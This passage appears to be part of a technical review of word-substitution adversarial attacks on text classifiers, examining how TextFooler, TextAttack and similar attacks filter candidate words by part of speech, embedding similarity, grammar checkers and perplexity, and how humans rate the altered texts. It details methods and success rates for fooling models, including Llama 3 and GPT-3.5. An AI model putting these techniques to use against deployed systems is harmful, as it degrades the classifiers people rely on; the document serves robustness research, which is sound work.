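Attacks from 2026 still draw on the older sources. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, attack models that match pictures with captions. They chose counter-fitted embeddings over a masked language model because a masked model may fill the gap between "I" and "you" with "love" or "hate". For each word, they take every neighbour above a similarity threshold. If a word has no counter-fitted vector, they use BERT-Attack's candidates instead. The attack changes only one word per caption, which limits the damage a bad candidate can do, but captions are short and that word may be the one that names what is in the picture.

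Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use a group of small classifiers to prepare altered texts, then test the texts on other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Their attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words from what they call a "synonym set". On Yelp reviews, it succeeded against these three models on 64% to 73% of the texts. That rate means little unless we know how many of the words in the set are synonyms in the sentences where the attack puts them. Chiang and Lee's simplest recommendation, to determine a word's sense before looking it up in WordNet, would at least rule out "bailiwick". It would also leave an attacker with only one candidate to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

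## What does a part-of-speech filter check, and which errors get past it?

Jin and colleagues gave TextFooler a part-of-speech filter to keep the altered texts mostly grammatical. It rejects candidates of a different word class from the original, such as "cleverly" for "clever". However, a word of the same class can still have the wrong ending or clash with its neighbours, and the filter sometimes accepts a word of a different class.

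### Taggers and tag sets

The filter gets its word classes from a tagger, a program that labels every word in a text. A dictionary is not enough because many English words belong to several classes, such as "show", which is a noun in "the show" and a verb in "they show". A tagger learns from hand-labelled sentences, using clues such as a word's ending and the words next to it.

The labels, called tags, can be coarse or fine. The documentation of NLTK, a Python library for language processing, shows both kinds for the sentence "John's big idea isn't all that bad". The fine tags mark "John" as a proper name (NNP), "idea" as a singular noun (NN) and "is" as a third-person singular verb (VBZ). The coarse tags mark "John" and "idea" as NOUN and "is" as VERB. Bond Lab's *Universal Tag Set* lists the twelve coarse tags, which Petrov, Das and McDonald proposed in 2012. Universal Dependencies, a related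 scheme, groups six fine tags under VERB.

| Fine tag | Verb form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VB | base form | to compare |
| VBP | present, other than third person singular | they compare |
| VBZ | present, third person singular | she compares |
| VBD | past tense | she compared |
| VBG | -ing form | comparing |
| VBN | past participle | she has compared |

A filter with coarse tags treats all six as equal. It lets "compares" replace "compare" anywhere, including after "can't".

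The designer of a filter must also decide whether to tag the candidate word alone or in the sentence. Tagging in the sentence handles ambiguous words better, because the surrounding words help show whether "plays", for example, is a plural noun or a verb. But the surrounding words can also cause tagging errors. A tagger may label any word after "very" as an adjective, so the filter can accept a substitute that is the wrong part of speech.

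### The settings in TextFooler and TextAttack

TextFooler's released code applies a looser rule than the one in Jin and colleagues' paper. It accepts a candidate if its coarse tag matches the original word's, or if one tag is NOUN and the other is VERB. In September 2020, a user asked on GitHub why nouns and verbs could replace each other. Someone who appears to be the code's author replied that there had been no time during the experiments to design finer rules, and that a noun can sometimes be replaced by an -ing form, which a strict rule would reject. The published results therefore probably come from the looser version, as with the word-similarity threshold.

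TextAttack's filter is adapted from TextFooler's. By default it uses NLTK's tagger and coarse tags, and it allows noun–verb swaps unless the user turns them off. To check a candidate in context, it takes up to four words before the position and up to three after it, tags this window once with the original word and once with the candidate, and compares the two words' tags.

Two details of the code can lead to odd results. By default, the filter checks a candidate beside the neighbouring words from the original text, even if the attack has already replaced some of them. If the candidate also occurs earlier in the window, the code uses the tag of that earlier occurrence instead.

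The noun–verb exemption is common. TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and BAE both have it. Chiang and Lee's overview of attack settings also lists it for TFAdjusted, a stricter variant of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker. A2T, an attack from 2021, has a part-of-speech filter without the exemption. The overview lists no part-of-speech filter for PWWS, BERT-Attack or the genetic attack, which relies on its language model instead.

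### Thirty candidates for "sets"

The table shows how much these settings matter for six of Chiang and Lee's 30 counter-fitted neighbours for "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". It compares TextFooler's filter, a coarse filter without the exemption, and a fine filter, assuming that the tagger makes no mistakes.

| Candidate | Fine tag | Coarse, swaps allowed | Coarse, no swaps | Fine | Effect on the headline |
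|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| establishes | VBZ | passes | passes | passes | grammatical, close in meaning |
| plays | VBZ | passes | passes | passes | grammatical, wrong meaning |
| determine | VBP | passes | passes | out | verb does not agree with "team" |
| defining | VBG | passes | passes | out | no main verb |
| stipulated | VBD | passes | passes | out | grammatical, but now in the past tense |
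| game | NN | passes | out | out | noun in place of the verb |

TextFooler's rule rejects none of the six and would reject none of the 30, because every word in the list is a noun or a verb, counting the French "jeu" and "jeux" as nouns. The fine filter would keep nine that are clearly third-person verbs: "defines", "matches", "provides", "prescribes", "establishes", "stipulates", "determines", "identifies" and "plays". It might also keep "toys" and "games", which can also be verbs. Most of these words are grammatical in the headline, but only two or three are close in meaning to "sets".

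TextFooler's attack on this text changed "sets" to "set" and turned the headline into "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline". Judged word by word, the part-of-speech filter worked fairly well. "Privy" is an adjective like "private", "remit" is a noun like "team", and "set" is a verb like "sets". "Lanza", a surname, presumably counts as a noun like "launch".

### Errors that pass

A coarse tag does not record number, tense or person, so the filter misses words with the wrong ending. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "their computer animated faces are very expressive" becomes "their computer animated face are very affective". The filter can also miss the wrong form of a pronoun. Morris and colleagues print a review in which "forces us to confront" became "vigour we to confronted". "Us" and "we" are both pronouns, and the attack could change "us" because TextFooler's long list of stop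 words omits it.

The filter can let a noun replace a verb, as when "vigour" replaced "forces" in the same review. Jin and colleagues report a similar case, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They attribute it to "biking" being a noun as well as a verb, which would make it a tagging problem. But the released code allows any noun to replace any verb, so it would have accepted "motorcycle" even if the tagger had labelled both words correctly.

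A part-of-speech filter can miss an error when the tagger mislabels a word. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence-similarity check but kept the part-of-speech filter, the sentence about the animated faces ended in "very diction" instead of "very expressive". Even the looser rule forbids replacing an adjective with a noun. The tagger most likely took "diction" for an adjective because it came after "very".

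A part-of-speech filter can also pass a verb that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". They class this as a problem of word sense. To testify can mean to show that something is true, but not to hold something up for inspection. The sentence is also ungrammatical in two ways. "Testify" has the wrong ending, which a fine filter would catch. "Testifies" would pass that filter but still be wrong, because one cannot testify money to somebody. Neither coarse nor fine tags record a verb's argument structure, which is the set of phrases the verb requires.

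A part-of-speech filter can also miss errors in auxiliary verbs. *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from an earlier attack that replaced "had" with "were", giving "Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison". Both words are past-tense verbs, so their tags match even in a fine-grained tag set.

**Articles and countable nouns.** Jin and colleagues include "The boys are in band garment" among their typical examples of successful attacks. The original word was "uniforms", which needs no article, but "garment" does. Fine tags would separate these two words because one is plural and the other singular. They would not separate "suggestion" from "advice", which are both singular nouns, although only "suggestion" can follow "a". The stop-word list also prevents the attack from replacing "a" and "an",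 so the article becomes wrong when a word starting with a consonant sound is replaced by one starting with a vowel sound, as in "a ok operating" from one altered review.

Besides wrong senses and bad grammar, Jin and colleagues name a third type of error, which resembles replacing "pie" with other foods. "A kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", even though the new sentence is grammatical and "kid" and "girl" have the same part-of-speech tag.

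### What a strict filter wrongly rejects

A stricter filter that uses fine-grained tags and forbids noun–verb swaps removes many errors, but it also removes good candidates, and most words have few of them.

The GitHub reply makes a valid point about -ing forms. According to TurkuNLP's copy of the Universal Dependencies guidelines, gerunds can share properties of nouns and verbs. In "Exercise is good for the heart", "training" would be a fair replacement for "exercise", but a tagger may label "training" as a verb form. A strict filter would then reject it, even with coarse tags.

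Adjectives that come from verbs cause a similar problem, and the exemption does not help with them. In "A moving story with a clever ending", "moving" is an adjective. If the tagger labels it as an -ing verb, even TextFooler's lenient filter rejects "poignant", the best candidate in the example, because an adjective may not replace a verb. The filter would accept "shifting" if the tagger gave it the same verb tag.

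A filter that uses fine tags also rejects changes of number or tense that leave the sentence grammatical. Replacing "staff" with "employees" in "The staff praised the plan" swaps a singular noun for a plural one, but the sentence is still grammatical. In the headline, "stipulated" fits grammatically despite its different tag. Whether a change of form makes a sentence ungrammatical depends on the other words in it, which a filter that compares two tags does not check.

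### How many grammar errors do the attacks add?

Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, to count the errors in each original text and its altered version. LanguageTool combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model for commonly confused words. TextFooler's version had more errors than the original in 50% of cases, and the genetic attack's version did in 32%.

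People hardly ever make some of these errors. The table lists seven LanguageTool rules that fired at least ten times as often on the altered texts as on the originals, across 3,115 examples from the two attacks combined.

| Error | Example from an altered text | Errors in originals | Errors in altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| -ing form directly after a pronoun | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
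| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "can't", "did" and the like | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun directly after a pronoun | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after "can" and the like | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Third-person verb after "they" and the like | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

The total rises from 67 to 1,054. Four of the rules concern verb forms and account for 641 of the errors in the altered texts. A filter that uses coarse tags lets these errors through, while one that uses fine tags would stop most of them. Either filter, if working, should have stopped "appreciative" if it replaced "appreciate", but the genetic attack has no part-of-speech filter, and the counts combine the two attacks.

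TextFooler has the filter, but it added errors to a larger share of texts than the genetic attack, which lacks it. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on three sets of reviews and the genetic attack only on IMDB. The different texts don't fully explain the result, because TextFooler also did worse on IMDB alone, where it added errors to 52.8% of the texts. Its share was higher on Yelp (61.2%) and lower on the short film reviews (28.3%), where it replaces fewer words per text. The figure for the short reviews may also be too low, because that dataset is in lower case and split into separate tokens, which makes it hard for LanguageTool to parse.

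Maheshwary and colleagues compared the attacks on the same victim model, a recurrent network trained on IMDB. They report the average percentage increase in grammar errors. The last column divides that increase by the percentage of words changed.

| Attack | Words changed | Increase in errors | Increase per 1% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 14.7% | 0.78% | 0.05 |
| TextFooler | 5.1% | 0.53% | 0.10 |
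| PWWS | 3.38% | 0.46% | 0.14 |
| Context-aware attack of Maheshwary and colleagues | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.10 |

Here the genetic attack adds the most errors overall but the fewest for the number of words it changes, which would fit with both sets of results. Its language model and stricter limit on word distance may prevent more grammatical errors than TextFooler's part-of-speech filter does. PWWS, which has neither a part-of-speech filter nor a language model, does worst in this table. On the short reviews, however, it added fewer errors than TextFooler (0.86% against 1.04%) while changing almost the same share of words. The comparison therefore doesn't consistently show that the filter helps, but the attacks differ in so many other ways that a real benefit could be hidden.

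The gap between the two attacks is largest on SNLI, whose sentences are short. Against BERT, TextFooler raised the number of errors by 9.7%, and the context-aware attack raised it by 1.9%. The context-aware attack uses a masked language model that takes the sentence as input, so its candidates tend to have the right form before any filtering. It can still make mistakes, but in "Vile and tacky are best adjectives to describe it", it replaced "adjectives" with the plural "words", while TextFooler chose the singular "qualifier".

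### Can a grammar checker catch the rest?

An attack can use LanguageTool to avoid the errors it detects, as TFAdjusted does at every step. Many original texts already contain errors, so TextAttack's grammar constraint limits how far the error count can rise above the original's. A replacement that removes one error and introduces another therefore passes, because the count stays the same.

Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted added grammar errors to 0% of texts. This result follows from the design, because LanguageTool both filters the texts and counts the errors. The figure doesn't cover errors that LanguageTool cannot detect.

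Chiang and Lee noticed many such errors when they read TFAdjusted's output. One news text contained the phrase "turmoil in world oil marketed", and its headline described Venezuela as preparing for a "Recall Voted". Both times, a verb form had replaced a noun. The exemption lets such swaps through the part-of-speech filter, and the strict similarity thresholds make them more likely, because another form of the same word is usually very close to the original.

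To find out how much LanguageTool misses, Chiang and Lee made errors on purpose. They took 1,039 texts from the AG's News test set in which the program had found nothing wrong, and changed the verbs by a fixed rule:

- Third-person singular verbs in the present tense went into the base form ("misses" to "miss").
- Past-tense verbs went into the -ing form ("won" to "winning").
- All other verb forms went into the third person singular ("hire" to "hires").

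The rule changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text, or about 22 for every 100 altered verbs. Chiang and Lee print three of the texts, which contain eight altered verbs in phrases such as "IBM to hires even more new workers" and "plans to has its biggest headcount". LanguageTool found no errors in these three. This is odd because it has a rule for wrong verb forms after "to", which fired 123 times in the study by Morris and colleagues.

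The test probably overstates the problem somewhat. Chiang and Lee say that their rule always makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, but one of their printed results, "Earnings per share rise compares with a year ago", is acceptable if "rise" is a noun. Four wrong verbs in one text may also be harder for the checker to detect than one, so the 22% figure may not hold for attacks that change only a few words. Even so, a checker that misses "to hires" cannot guarantee correct grammar, so the error counts of Morris and colleagues are probably too low, at least for verb forms.

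LanguageTool may also be too strict in other ways. If Chiang and Lee checked all 7,600 texts in the AG's News test set, it flagged errors in more than 86% of these ordinary news items, perhaps because of names, abbreviations and leftover web markup.

The checker rejects few texts that the other constraints would accept. When Morris and colleagues removed it from TFAdjusted, the attack success rate rose by less than two percentage points on each of five datasets.

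### Fluency scores and corrected endings

A language model can judge grammar without explicit rules, because ungrammatical sentences are improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words, where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Lower values mean more predictable text. Wang and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and reject a candidate if it raises the sentence's perplexity by more than 20.

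A fluency score can catch errors that tags cannot represent, such as "testifies the ransom money" and "an advice", which are improbable even though every tag is right. But the score penalizes anything unusual, so a filter based on it may reject a rare word that fits perfectly and accept a common word with the wrong meaning.

The effect of a bad replacement on perplexity also depends on the text's length, because the formula averages over all the words. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 100 and a replacement makes one word 1,000 times less likely without affecting the others. This multiplies the perplexity by 1,000^(1/n), where n is the number of words. Perplexity rises to 141 in a 20-word sentence but only to 103.5 in a 200-word review, so a fixed limit between those values would reject the replacement only in the sentence. A fixed limit therefore works better on single sentences, or on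 a short window around the replacement, than on whole reviews.

The genetic attack ranks candidates by probability and needs no fixed limit, so it avoids the effect of length. However, it can still rank an unsuitable word first if none of the eight candidates is suitable.

A more direct remedy for wrong endings is to correct the candidate instead of rejecting it. A program can reduce "determine" to its base form, look up the fine tag of "sets" and produce "determines". Chiang and Lee created their verb errors with LemmInflect, a tool that generates the forms of a word, and it could also generate the correct forms. In the headline, this would make "determine", "defining" and "stipulated" usable, whereas a fine filter rejects all three. It would turn "can't compares" into "can't compare", but it could not fix "testify the ransom money".

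The methods therefore complement one another. Correcting word endings keeps more candidates available, a strict part-of-speech filter stops nouns from replacing verbs, and a fluency score can catch some of the verbs and nouns that do not fit the words around them. A grammar checker adds less than one might expect, particularly for verbs.

### Tests of the filter itself

The best way to measure what a part-of-speech filter contributes would be to run the same attack with and without it, but the main studies of TextFooler kept the filter throughout. Jin and colleagues removed the word ranking and the sentence-similarity check. Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity threshold, the sentence-similarity threshold and the grammar checker from TFAdjusted one at a time.

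Wang and colleagues attacked dependency parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Preserving grammar matters even more for a parser than for a text classifier, because a replacement that changes the structure also changes the correct answer. The attack takes candidate replacements from BERT, counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet, and passes them through up to four filters. They started with the part-of-speech filter and added the others one at a time.

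| Filters | Attack success rate | Perplexity of the altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89% | 326 |
| + word similarity | 75% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 255 |
| + perplexity limit | 44% | 140 |

With only the part-of-speech filter, the altered texts had about two and a half times the perplexity of the original newspaper texts, which was 128. The table has no row without that filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped. The large improvement in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-2 was used both to apply the perplexity limit and to measure the result.

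Together, the four filters cut the average number of candidates per word from 28.6 to 0.5 for BERT's proposals and from 20.5 to 2.1 for embedding neighbours. Three postgraduate students with experience in parsing then compared 100 original sentences with their altered versions. By majority vote, they judged that the grammatical structure had stayed the same in 85.

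## Can similarity scores tell a synonym from a wrong word?

A part-of-speech filter lets an attack replace "moving" with either "poignant" or "shifting", because it does not check meaning. Many attacks therefore also measure the cosine similarity between the old and new wording and reject a replacement that scores too low. In tests, these scores were poor at separating synonyms of the right sense from synonyms of the wrong one, and other forms of the same word scored higher than both.

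### The two constraints and their thresholds

The word-level constraint compares only the original word and its replacement, usually by their counter-fitted embeddings. The passage-level constraint compares a sentence encoder's vectors for the text before and after the replacement. Most attacks encode only the replaced word and the seven words on each side, so that a long text doesn't dilute the change.

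The table gives the settings that Chiang and Lee list for five attacks.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum passage similarity | Passage encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 15-word window |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset | whole text |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15-word window |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15-word window |

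A2T uses a small relative of BERT as its encoder, and the others use the Universal Sentence Encoder. TFAdjusted's thresholds come from human ratings, but most other thresholds have no such basis. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often don't explain why they chose a threshold such as 0.85.

TextFooler's released code sets the minimum word similarity at 0.5, the value Morris and colleagues also give, while Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024), which uses a TextFooler-style attack to test explanations of model decisions, also lowered the minimum from 0.7 to 0.5 after finding discrepancies with the standard settings.

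To apply its passage threshold, TextFooler's code converts the cosine into an angle θ, in radians. The usual formula for angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for opposite ones. According to TextAttack's programmers, the original code left out the division by π. It computed 1 − θ and required at least 0.5, so it allowed angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.878). With the correct formula, a minimum of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and rejected almost nothing. TextAttack uses the correct formula and raises the minimum to 0.841, which gives the same 29-degree limit.

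The attacks also differ in what they compare the new passage with. BAE compares it with the text just before the latest replacement. TextAttack's version of TextFooler does the same, as in Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, but Chiang and Lee write in their overview that TextFooler compares it with the original text.

### Why one word barely moves a passage vector

A simplified encoder shows the difficulty. Suppose that it adds up the vectors of the n words in a passage, and that every word vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. An attack replaces one word, and the cosine between the old and new word is c. The new word is also at right angles to the rest of the passage. Each unchanged word then contributes 1 to the numerator of the cosine formula, and the replaced word contributes c. Both passage vectors have length √n, so

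cos(original, altered) = (n − 1 + c) / n = 1 − (1 − c) / n

The effect of the replacement shrinks in proportion to the length of the passage.

| Replacement | 5 words | 15 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close synonym (c = 0.8) | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated word (c = 0) | 0.800 | 0.933 | 0.995 |
| Word with the opposite vector (c = −1) | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.990 |

With TextFooler's minimum similarity of 0.878, this encoder would accept an unrelated word in any passage of nine words or more. With TFAdjusted's 0.98 and a 15-word window, it would accept only words with a c of at least 0.7. Antonyms do not belong in the bottom row because their vectors tend to be close together, and an encoder may score them much like synonyms.

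Real encoders do more than add up words, but they can have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder. It compares a 44-word sentence, which states that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants, with a version that uses "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised their cosine similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. This is a single pair, but it shows that a passage-level score can rise when the meaning is reversed.

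### Testing the word-level score

Chiang and Lee tested the word-level constraint on AG's News texts that TextFooler had attacked. For each replaced word, they collected synonyms for the sense used in the text, synonyms for its other senses, antonyms, other forms of the word, and random words from the news texts. They then computed the cosine similarity between each of these words and the original in the counter-fitted embeddings.

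A useful threshold would accept the matched-sense synonyms and reject the rest. Its precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and its recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that it accepts. Raising the threshold never raises recall, but ideally it raises precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the results across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.0, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the value for random guessing, which is correct if the two groups are the same size.

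| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is nearly perfect because counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart. The result for wrong senses was unlikely to be good because each spelling has only one vector. The similarity between "recommend" and "urge" is therefore the same in a film review as in a travel warning, and no threshold can accept "urge" in one and reject it in the other. The last figure is below 0.5, which means other forms of a word tend to score higher than its synonyms.

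These results make the constraint look better than it is in one respect. It does best against antonyms and random words, which TextFooler rarely considers because it takes candidates only from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the embeddings. The most common bad candidates are neighbours that are neither synonyms nor other forms of the word, such as "appliance" for "team". They make up about nine in ten of TextFooler's replacements, but Chiang and Lee left them out of the test. They are probably harder to reject than random words because their embeddings are already close to the original's.

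### Testing the sentence encoder

The passage-level constraint does look at context, so it might catch wrong senses. To test this, Chiang and Lee filled one to ten of the positions where TextFooler had changed a word with replacements of a single type. They then compared the result with the original text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder and a 15-word window.

Similarity fell as the number of replacements grew, but the type of replacement made little difference:

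- Synonyms of the right and wrong sense scored equally high on average.
- Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.
- Other forms of the same word scored highest.
- Random frequent words scored lowest of these, but mostly stayed above about 0.80.

Many attacks set the threshold at around 0.85 or lower, so a text with several random words in it can come close to passing. Scores also vary widely around the averages, and those for the different types overlap so much that no single threshold separates good replacements from bad ones. Encoding the whole text instead of a window raised the scores further, as expected from the calculation above.

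The similarity constraint can stop an attack when many bad replacements accumulate in one window, if it compares the altered text with the original. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG's News text. Comparing each new version with the previous step instead removes most of this protection.

### Why a higher threshold favours inflected forms

Raising the thresholds leaves fewer candidates, and synonyms tend to drop out first because other forms of the original word score higher on both measures. Plurals, participles and other inflected forms therefore tend to make up a growing share of the candidates that remain.

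TFAdjusted, with its minimums of 0.9 and 0.98, shows the effect. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, it changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. The attack is a legitimate success because the meaning is almost the same and a reader would still call the review negative. But the same preference produced "world oil marketed", where the new ending breaks the grammar. Some synonyms do meet the minimums, as in a news text about trade sanctions where the attack replaced "goods" with "wares" and "tax" with "taxation".

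Zhan and colleagues found a matching pattern in a larger experiment. They attacked BERT on three datasets, with candidates from six sources, and varied the minimum word-level and passage-level similarities from 0.5 to 0.95. The word-level constraint lowered the success rate and consistently increased grammar errors. The passage-level constraint also lowered the success rate but made the altered texts less noticeable on most automatic measures. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, however, grammar errors increased on some datasets at thresholds above 0.90. Inflected forms could explain the errors, though Zhan and colleagues do not make that connection. They counted errors with LanguageTool, which misses many wrong verb forms, so the real increase may be larger.

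Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the word-level constraint for attacks that need to escape notice. They keep a passage-level constraint, but replace the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which compares the texts word by word using vectors that depend on context. BERTScore reduced the attacks' success rate less than the encoder did. That alone does not make it the better filter, because a filter that lets more bad words through would have the same effect.

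### TextFooler without its sentence check

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT with and without the passage-level constraint. MultiNLI in the table is a dataset like SNLI with more varied texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, with check | Without check | Similarity, with check | Without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
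| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Removing the check slightly raised the attack's success rate. The largest increase was on MR, a dataset of short movie reviews, where the rate rose from 86.6% to 92.8%. The check therefore prevented only a small share of successful attacks, even though most of the candidates were not synonyms.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the check effectively filters out irrelevant words. Their main numerical evidence is that similarity drops without it, but they used the same encoder for the check and for measuring the result. They did not ask people to rate the texts from the unchecked attack. They do print two pairs of examples. In the sentence about animated faces, the attack chose "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. In the other pair, the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place" became "melrose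 spot" with the check and "melrose mise" without it. "Spot" is the better synonym for "place", but *Melrose Place* is a television series, so both versions lose the reference.

On SNLI, the check made hardly any difference. Jin and colleagues suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. Another possible reason is that the check did not run. TextAttack's version skips it for texts shorter than the 15-word window, and SNLI's sentences average eight words. If the original code does the same, most SNLI sentences went unchecked. The average similarity of 0.45 supports this, since the code was supposed to enforce a minimum of 0.5.

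Jin and colleagues also found that the share of changed words almost fully predicted the similarity score, with an r² of 0.94 for text classification and 0.97 for the two entailment datasets. They took this to suggest that both measures are useful for judging how much a text has changed. The correlation also fits Chiang and Lee's finding that the encoder's similarity scores depend more on the number of replacements than on their quality, but it is weak evidence for that finding because all the replacements came from the same attack and probably varied little in quality.

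### Do newer encoders do better?

Some encoders score higher than the Universal Sentence Encoder (2018) on the STS Benchmark, the usual test of how closely a model's similarity scores match human ratings of sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.865 for a BERT model fine-tuned for the task. But an encoder that does well on varied sentence pairs can still fail on pairs that differ in one word.

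Chiang and Lee repeated their test with four other encoders. Two strong general-purpose models, one of them trained on a billion text pairs, gave results much like those of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two smaller models fine-tuned on the STS Benchmark separated antonyms from synonyms better. One of these was the encoder from A2T, which still did not reliably separate right senses from wrong ones. The encoder's publisher has since marked it as outdated because its embeddings are low quality, so an encoder's overall quality poorly predicts how well it detects bad replacements.

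More recent encoders handle negation and antonyms better. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports results on a benchmark that combines the two. Older encoders averaged 33.32%, no better than random guessing (33.33%), apparently because they gave the highest score to the sentence with the most words in common. Newer ones averaged 58.64%, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that only some encoders could tell a negation from a harmless inserted word. An attack that uses a recent encoder should therefore catch more antonyms, but the choice of model matters, and neither test covers synonyms of the wrong sense.

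### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It can catch changes that barely lower a similarity score, such as replacing "kid" with "girl". A strict filter would require each text to follow from the other.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model to filter sentences whose meaning they had deliberately changed, for example by inserting a negation or an antonym. They kept a pair of original and changed sentences only if the model was more than 90% confident of a contradiction. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found a changed meaning in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and dataset. This is weak support for the filter because nearly all the pairs should have differed in meaning before it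 was applied. The check also doesn't measure how many changed meanings the filter would miss in an attack. For example, replacing "study" with "bailiwick" can make a sentence meaningless without contradicting the original.

A large language model can also rate a replacement directly. The attack in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) prompts the model to score the similarity of the original and altered sentences from 1 to 10, and rejects any replacement that scores below a threshold. As before, a higher threshold keeps the text closer to the original but makes the attack fail more often.

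*perturber* (2026), which describes a service that makes small changes to texts, compares a judge with an encoder. The judge decided that 74% of the word-level changes kept the meaning, against 100% of the formatting changes. Its verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity, so the two often disagree, and the comparison does not show which is right when they do. The paper also warns that a judge may approve texts just because they look nearly identical, and most word substitutions produce such texts.

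*PTEB* (2025) compared similarity ratings from three language-model judges with human ratings. The average rank correlation was at least 0.80 for sentences under 10 words, but 0.64 for sentences of 20 words or more, and only 0.32 for the long sentences in one dataset. The judges were open models from 2025, so stronger current models may do better. The ratings also measure general similarity, while checking a substitution requires a narrower judgement about whether one word keeps the meaning. Still, the results suggest showing a judge only the sentence with the replaced word, not a whole review of 150 or 200 words.

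## Do readers find the altered text natural and unchanged in meaning?

An attack's filters only approximate what a reader would notice, so researchers also ask people to judge the altered text. The first results were favourable. Jin and colleagues showed judges 100 short film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a recurrent network and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task.

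| Measure | Short film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Agreement between the labels of original and altered texts | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges called each altered sentence similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

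Morris and colleagues obtained much lower ratings for meaning. They took 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset and asked ten crowdworkers about each one. The crowdworkers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Both averages are below 4 ("agree"), the minimum they propose.

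### How the wording of the question matters

Morris and colleagues attribute the high early scores partly to the word "similar". Two sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "the food was good" and "the food was bad", look similar even if they mean different things. In their own survey, Morris and colleagues asked about the changes and highlighted the characters that differed, so readers could not overlook a new word.

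On the short film reviews, TextFooler scored 3.37 out of 5 in their survey. That is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues report. The question wording may not explain the whole gap, because the judges, answer options and victim model also differed, and neither team asked the same people both questions. Highlighting the changes may also have made the crowdworkers stricter than ordinary readers. The crowdworkers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

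In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) asked readers separately whether the altered text was "a good paraphrase" of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. For each attack and setting, they used 50 successful attacks on Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. At TextFooler's stronger setting, 74% of the answers called the text a good paraphrase, and 74% called it natural, compared with 72% for unaltered reviews. But only 69% of the answers gave the original sentiment, compared with 86% for unaltered reviews, and 21% gave the opposite one.

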